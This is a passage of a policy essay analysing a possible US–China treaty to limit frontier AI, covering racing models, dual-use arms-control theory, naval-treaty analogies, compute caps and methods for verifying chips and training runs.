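When the outcome is more uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, is more reassuring about laggards. In that model, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

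Anyone who believes that losing control of AI could mean human extinction would easily meet the lower threshold. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a separate analysis for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) likewise found that adding accumulating catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. But cooperation in the models depends on governments believing in the danger, and it is hard to establish what they believe.

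Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is rising. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Biden administration required developers to share safety results with the government, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of safety institutes. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

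This evidence is weaker than it looks. The official steps are from 2023 and 2024, and none required a government to give up a capability. The polls are largely American, and nothing in the list measures what Chinese leaders think. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which also published the call for a ban. More recently, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting by mid-September 2026, but in October neither government seemed willing to pursue a slowdown. Both apparently consider the danger serious enough to discuss, but that is far from accepting a limit because of it.

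### If the winner could keep its lead for good

Even a government that fears a catastrophe may refuse a limit if it expects to win the AI race permanently. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some agreements on strategic weapons rested partly on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it and that neither would get far ahead. An AI race that ends in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. A state that expects to fall behind would welcome monitoring, while the leader would see it as a threat to its advantage. Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

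One supporter of racing argues that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, because once the winner has a system, the loser cannot build its own in retaliation. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this argument in order to disagree with it.

Gan's example leaves this problem out, since a joint pause there gives each state the same share of control as a race would. Suppose instead that the leader expects 90 per cent of control from a race, and that a joint limit would let its rival draw level and take half. The race is now worth 1.96 to the leader instead of 1.0, so its gain from restraint shrinks from 1.5 to 0.54. That gain would justify only 0.02 findings a month, but deterring the leader from cheating would take 0.069. Its rival's gain grows from 1.5 to 2.46. The weaker state is therefore eager to sign and the stronger one refuses, as Daley expects,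 although both would gain from a limit if monitoring it were no burden.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game) and that cooperation is in each side's interest. This conclusion depends on the side in the lead accepting that these risks are large, and it would not persuade one that was confident of winning quickly and safely.

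Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gets, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. The record so far gives the first claim some support, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models, partly by learning from them. But an AI system that could do most of its own research might give its developer a lead that today's models cannot.

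Uncertainty about the outcome may encourage restraint more than either argument does. Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Roussel and colleagues calculated thresholds that fall when the winner is harder to predict, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are less dangerous when a small lead doesn't decide them. All three suggest negotiating before anyone has reason to feel certain of the outcome. A leader could also compensate the state behind it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, but the rivals can sustain it in fewer circumstances when being ahead brings high rewards.

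The objection that one side might gain a lasting lead is therefore sound but incomplete, and it gives the leader much more reason than the follower to refuse a limit. A government that refuses on these grounds needs good reason to believe that it will win, that its system will stay under control, and that nobody will catch up afterwards, and a lead of six or seven months establishes none of these.

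### Whether each side believes it is racing

All of these models also assume that both governments want to win. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes the race between the United States and China as likely to intensify. In Washington, David Sacks said that every month counts, which leaves little doubt that he wanted to win. For China, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But Wu runs a company, and his plans do not show how the Chinese leadership would rank the four outcomes.

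Whether a government would race depends on how much it values strategic control. In Gan's example, control is worth four times as much as survival without it. If a government valued control less than twice as much, an unanswered breakout would be worth less to it than joint restraint, and it would do better to wait than to race, whatever its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if Beijing wanted AI mainly for its economy and its own security, an American sprint could create the competitor it was meant to beat.

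States have misread such a race before. American scientists working on the atomic bomb feared that Germany might build one first, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite that uncertainty as one reason the United States put speed ahead of safety. Albert Einstein, who had backed the effort, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

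## Choosing what to limit in a technology with civilian uses

The choice of what to limit affects how much each state must reveal to its rival and how easily either can check compliance. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who published a theory of this problem in 2023, are pessimistic about agreements to limit AI.

### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

Almost every weapon has some related civilian technology, so Vaynman and Volpe ask in what way a technology is dual-use rather than whether it is. The first of their two measures is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the two versions look like, whether factories make them the same way, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. Where distinguishability is low, a state can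 pass off violations as civilian activity, and its rivals need more information to catch it.

The second measure is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. It determines how much an inspection reveals. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones and an inspector visits a civilian drone factory. The inspector may learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, where to bomb to prevent it, and how a commercial firm designs its power systems. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's non-nuclear forces.

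Combining the two measures gives four situations:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970. Neither problem is serious, and agreements are easiest. | Warships. States can watch from outside, or allow inspections with tight limits. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970. States need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. |

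To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons in the modern era. They found 24 and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time, so the list produced 29 cases. They graded each case high or low on both measures, then used histories of the negotiations to see which problems had hindered agreement.

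Five cases had both problems: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. Only one of the five produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and its verification was so weak that they count it as support for the theory.

Five cases is a small sample, and the two scholars graded the cases themselves. Technologies that changed category provide better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both, but Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Washington stopped asking for inspections, and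 the two sides agreed on limits.

Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did few things, and their purpose was clear from their appearance. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Hostility between the American and Soviet governments cannot fully explain this, because they signed a missile treaty in June 1979, during the first round.

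### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. Any sign that a system is military would lie in its code, and a state that opened its code to inspectors might expose many other weapons and products. Klyman and Piliero (2024) similarly argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium, which marks a line between peaceful and military nuclear programmes. Both pairs recommend that states limit behaviour instead of technology.

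Vaynman and Volpe's forecast, however, concerns limits on military AI that leave civilian AI alone. A treaty on frontier AI would cap the most capable systems, whoever owned them. Inspectors would need to find out only whether a developer had exceeded the cap, not what its system was for. That would remove much of the difficulty of telling military systems from civilian ones, but the limit would then burden civilian users too.

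The study also left out components such as microprocessors, because a component is not a weapon by itself, so its results are little evidence about a limit on chips. Integration remains a serious obstacle because a large data centre may hold the secrets of hundreds of customers. The inspection methods in the next section have to address this problem.

### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows the advantage of limiting something negotiators can count. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy all had reasons to stop building warships. According to the U.S. Navy, voters in Britain, France and Italy were tired of high defence spending. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too.

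The negotiators chose the capital ship, meaning the battleship and the battlecruiser. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these totals, in tons:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, after replacement | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

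For the three largest navies, both rows follow the same ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The treaty also named the ships each navy could keep: 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and ten for each of the others. Britain kept the *Hood*, which, at 41,200 tons, was well over the new limit.

EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference* records that the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year moratorium on new battleships. Under the treaty, the five powers abandoned their building programmes and could lay down new capital ships only as scheduled replacements. As exceptions, the United States could finish two ships, Britain could build two, and France and Italy could start new ones in 1927, 1929 and 1931. In the London treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and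 Reduction of Naval Armament*), the parties gave up their right to start replacements from 1931 to 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy.

Battleships suited a treaty because they were few and huge, and their guns and armour set them apart from merchant ships. The parties had no inspectors and relied on their own intelligence gathering. The treaty did little harm to merchant shipping. One article barred owners from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening the decks to take guns of up to six inches.

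The Washington Naval Treaty was weakest on warships just below battleship size. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no total for cruisers, so a navy could build as many as it could afford. The leading navies built cruisers up to both limits, and they kept competing in cruisers until the London treaty set totals for the United States, Britain and Japan.

Some effort also moved into aircraft carriers, which suggests that limiting the leading weapon of the day may speed the development of its successor. The treaty let each navy build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons from hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States and Japan both did so, and carriers went on to matter more than battleships in the Pacific war.

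### Five things a treaty on AI could limit

No object in AI is as convenient as a battleship. Each candidate has a different cost for civilians and leaves a different way round:

| Limit on | What inspectors could count | Civilian value lost | Where effort would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chips, buildings, electricity | Computing for everyone, including people who only use existing models | Small or hidden sites, more efficient chips, countries outside the treaty |
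| Training compute | Calculations in each training run | Better general-purpose models | Better algorithms and data, more computing when a model answers |
| Measured capabilities | Test results | The least, if tests pick out only dangerous skills | Skills that the tests miss, changes made after testing |
| Research topics | Researchers, projects, publications | Useful science close to the banned topics | Small secret teams, other approaches to AI |
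| Particular uses | Incidents and deployments | Very little | Everything short of the banned use |

Chips are the easiest to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with the power of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But a cap on the number of chips is crude, because the same chip can be used to train a dangerous new model or to run an existing one for everyday tasks such as writing a letter.

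A cap on training compute would let people keep using existing models while preventing developers from training much larger ones. The disadvantage is that inspectors cannot tell from outside a building how many calculations are being done inside, so they need some access to what the chips are doing.

Governments' real concern is capability, and Plan A limits it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A test can reveal a dangerous system only after it exists, when someone may already have copied it. Results also depend on the tester's skill, since a new way of prompting can get much better work out of an old model. Tests are therefore more useful as a warning that another limit is too loose than as the limit itself.

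Research is even harder to count, although it involves fewer people than one might expect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences. A government could track many of them, somewhat limiting their freedom, but it could not easily know what a small group was thinking about.

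Limits on use have the best record between hostile states. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. They suggest a similar American–Chinese statement on using AI in influence operations. Vaynman and Volpe concede that the main drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for stolen trade secrets, but it is a poor way to deal with an AI system that escapes control. Limits on use also would not slow the race, because each side could keep building more capable systems.

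The best main limit is on training compute, supported by a register of chips. Training compute can be counted, and a limit on it applies before a dangerous system exists, without restricting the AI services people already use.

### The numbers in the draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros), above which states would ban both the development and the use of AI systems. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. The parties would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year.

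Scher and colleagues kept the upper figure and added much more detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and they want a halt that could last for decades. Their limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 | Banned |
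| Permitted training with more than 10^22 | The state reports it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training with less than 10^22 | No oversight |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only at a declared site, within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force |

The paper calls these numbers guesses, but they are consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, the chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24. A cheat with an undeclared set of chips could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would be very slow. The rule on existing models is weaker, because the same 16 chips would reach 10^23 calculations in about ten weeks.

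Like the naval limits, the cap is below what the parties already have. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Many of these are free to download and nobody can recall them, so they would survive, as the *Hood* did. The draft restricts only how much further anyone may train them.

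The draft also resembles the cruiser rule because it limits the size of each training run but not the total. This matters less for runs above 10^22, since inspectors can refuse a suspicious series of them. A developer could do as many runs below that size as it liked.

Civilian users would keep today's services but lose most of the improvement they could otherwise expect. To reduce that loss, a technical body could allow exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medicine and safety tests. However, either Washington or Beijing could veto an exception, and either country's inspectors could block a medium-sized project, perhaps for commercial reasons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version from If Anyone Builds It with the same training limits, makes obstruction harder. Under this version, a council of 15 states makes the decisions, most by majority vote, and a project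 may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

The most serious objection to a compute cap is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model trained just under the cap would match today's gpt-oss-120B after about 18 months, even if everyone obeyed the treaty.

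The limit on chips has the same problem, but worse. To keep the same protection, the parties would have to cut the threshold from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to worry about consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should.

The estimate dates from before developers began to rely heavily on models that reason at length before answering, so the present rate could be quite different. The conclusion survives a wide range of rates:

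| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run at the cap is worth after three years, in today's calculations | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 5 times | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.7 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. But researchers made these gains while they had more and more computing power for experiments. A treaty that took away much of that power would probably slow them down, though nobody knows by how much.

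Scher and colleagues respond by restricting the research itself. Their draft covers work that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. They say that research bans are normally a bad idea, but that they included this one because a cap on compute alone would fail.

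Scher and colleagues are right that the cap needs this kind of support, but a research ban makes the treaty depend on what is hardest to check. They acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A ban could help a good deal by slowing the public exchange of ideas, but it could still miss a secret government project.

The other safeguard is to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. The technical body would test medium-sized models to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. Its head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and Chinese governments both approved it. If they disagreed, the old threshold would stand and allow more capable models every month. It would be better to write yearly cuts into the treaty and let the two governments agree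 to skip one when tests showed that algorithms had not improved. The limit would then keep tightening during a deadlock, which would strengthen the position of the side that wants to keep the limit.

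## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Inspectors who look for breaches may also learn a state's secrets, a risk that Gan's monitoring thresholds leave out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to defeat it, and often no level of monitoring does both.

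### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If it fails, the watcher still notices it with probability τ (tau), which is higher when the state admits inspectors. Leaving out the discount that both apply to future gains, the state will keep the deal if

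[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- S is the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for complying, which the state loses once its cheating comes to light.
- G is how much better off the state is with the new weapon than under punishment.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. If λ is 0.1, k is 0.1, S is 3 and G is 10, the watcher needs at least a 22 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If the state is more skilled and λ is 0.2, the watcher needs at least a 54 per cent chance.

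The ceiling exists because inspectors also learn where a state is weak. The more they see, the more their government could gain by attacking, or by building up its own forces, while the information is fresh. Beyond some level of openness, that government would rather do one of these than keep the deal. An agreement can rely on inspections only if the floor is below the ceiling. If the watcher's satellites and spies already reveal enough to meet the floor, the two sides don't need inspections and the ceiling doesn't matter.

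In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could safely let inspectors go everywhere. The obstacle to a deal would then be secrecy rather than mistrust. That conclusion is too strong for AI, since the model assumes that monitoring costs little and never raises a false alarm. But it suggests that drafters should put as much effort into protecting the inspected state's secrets as into detecting cheating.

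Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation for the obstruction, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. They cite Gregory Koblentz, who found ample evidence against it, including recordings in which Iraqi officials worried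 that inspections would endanger the regime.

Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors, but limits on armies and air forces needed them because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and civilian aircraft factories into military ones. Britain refused inspections, which would mainly have exposed its weakness. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If France had seen these shortages, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

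The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance without exposing secrets in their talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either. In the second round, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar instrument. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

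The three periods cover almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety, so they are good evidence that the trade-off can block agreement, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

A sensor that reveals only one fact is the best model for checking compliance with an AI treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* objects that nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. The lack of such a measure is a problem for a limit on capabilities, but much less of a problem for a cap on training compute.

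### What four inspection systems revealed

Four existing or former systems struck this balance in different places:

| System | What other parties could see | What stayed private | What they missed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Only what their own intelligence found | Everything else | Most of the Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons, and factories that handle listed chemicals | Unrelated products and processes | Weapons that Syria never declared |
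| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991 | Declared nuclear material | Every building without such material | A secret programme to enrich uranium |
| START and New START | Numbers and locations of long-range missiles and bombers | The design of the warheads | Warheads in storage and short-range weapons |

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no other government had the right to inspect the site. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. States later negotiated an inspection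 system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose defensive research and trade secrets without catching cheats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is far more demanding. Each member declares its chemical weapons and the factories that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and visit the factories to check that nobody is diverting chemicals. When they analyse samples, they can set their software to display only the listed chemicals, so that a company's other products stay private. By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all the weapons they had declared.

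Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site that another state has not declared. The accused state may not refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and take up to 108 hours to let inspectors in. No state appears to have ever requested one. Members have asked the organisation's staff more than once to be better prepared for one, according to OPCW (2025). After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, the United States and its allies launched air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. States may be reluctant partly because an accuser has to disclose what it knows, and Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that such disclosures can make later cheating harder to detect.

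Syria shows that a state can leave chemical weapons out of its declaration. It joined the convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors could search widely only after he fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) describes a visit that January to a military base with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. In March a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred further sites might have been involved, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Inspectors confirmed in May that Assad had hidden dozens of chemical munitions from them, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports. It adds that members, the United States above all, were paying their dues so late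 that the OPCW might have to cut back its work in Syria.

Iraq's nuclear programme exposed the same weakness earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material under its safeguards, the accounting and inspections that keep such material in peaceful use. It found the declared material in place. Meanwhile Iraq was building equipment to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors were already visiting. They discovered the extent of this work only after Iraq's defeat in 1991 opened the country to them.

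In response, the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its production of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. The state may still shield commercial secrets. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

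START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, covered American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Under New START, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, gave each item a serial number and reported when it moved. They checked the lists by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

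This is the most useful of the four systems for AI. Neither side could see everything, but the hosts did not know which missile the visitors would pick, so any false entry could be exposed. Inspections were also routine, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical convention is an accusation. A treaty on AI should copy the annual quota. The system still depended on continuing consent. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, although the treaty stayed in force long afterwards.

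### Finding the chips

Inspectors of AI would have to answer four questions, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developed from a framework that the IAEA uses:

1. Does the state have large data centres that it has not declared?
2. Do its declared data centres do work that it has not declared?
3. Did the declared work take place as described?
4. Does that work comply with the rules?

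Answering three of the questions well is not enough, because anyone cheating would exploit the one inspectors answer worst. In Iraq and Syria, inspectors were good at checking what governments had declared but bad at detecting what those governments had left out.

For AI too, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as limits become stricter. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The paper relies on a single analysis, in which a computer program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Small sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and millions of businesses use as much electricity as a site with 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule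 out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state was actively hiding it, though intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

On these figures, observation from outside could not enforce the draft cap of 10^24 calculations that Scher and colleagues propose. At the speed assumed earlier for the 16-chip rule, 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in little more than a day. A run of 10^26 calculations, a hundred times larger, would take 10,000 H100s about four months. Outside observation could therefore help to enforce a cap of around 10^26, at least against a state that made little effort at concealment.

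Tracking chips is more promising than searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it partly because several small data centres can increasingly work together as one. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC dominates chip production, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could register each new chip and follow it to a declared site.

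A register would be most reliable for chips made after the treaty began, because some older chips would be hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are, since Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of them. The initial declarations would therefore need the closest scrutiny.

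The chips could help confirm their own locations. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. The method also requires chips that protect the secret key they use to sign their replies.

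### Seeing what the chips are doing

To enforce a training cap, inspectors also need to know what the chips did. Ansari rated 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table draws on those ratings, and on Baker and colleagues for network recorders and personnel:

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | How many chips a site has, and whether they are running | Usable now, if the state grants access |
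| Power records and satellite images | Whether a large data centre exists | Usable now for large sites |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but omits companies' own data centres |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Timed signals | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering; versions that resist tampering need research |
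| Patterns of power and network use | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether a declaration is true | Needs research |
| Recorders on the network between chips | Whether chips did only the declared work | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips | How many calculations a chip has made | Needs research, then years to spread |
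| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any of the four questions | Usable soon, but of uncertain effectiveness |

The verification methods that are ready to use tend to reveal the most. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once. They are right that this is technically possible, but Britain, Iraq and the Soviet Union refused physical access. Methods that would let a state prove its compliance while giving inspectors less access are mostly still in development.

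So that inspectors could repeat parts of the training, a developer would save copies of its model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. The inspectors would pick two copies, repeat the calculations between them and see whether the result matched the second copy. They would do this on a small group of computers that both sides had examined, and only the verdict would leave the facility. Nobody has yet built such a facility to the standard that two rival states would require. Results can also vary slightly from one run to the next, so inspectors must be able to tell harmless variation from a false record.

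*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a whole group of chips and the outside world, at the point where the data centre connects to the internet. Inspectors could then check a developer's declaration against this record without having to trust each chip.

Other proposals use the chips' own security features. With confidential computing, a protected part of a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved and releases only its result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software, to run confidential safety tests. The pilot falls far short of what checking a treaty would require. According to Ansari, the version on the H100 does not yet protect work spread over many chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Baker and colleagues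 expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust a security feature designed by an American company. Separate recording devices, which both governments could take apart and examine, would avoid much of that problem.

Researchers also disagree about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. People could keep using existing models, but large training runs would become very inefficient. Ansari is more sceptical because developers are learning to train with less communication, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) over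 ordinary internet connections. The limit still looks worth having as a supplement, since it reveals nothing about code, but relying on it for a treaty lasting many years would be risky.

Meters that count calculations inside each chip would be the most direct check. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into wide enough use would take about four more. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, meters would not be common until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Governments that want an agreement sooner have to choose between more intrusive inspections and a looser limit that they can check with cruder measurements.

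Ansari argues that equipment should reveal tampering but need not make it impossible, which is the standard the IAEA applies. A broken seal does not prove that a state cheated, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

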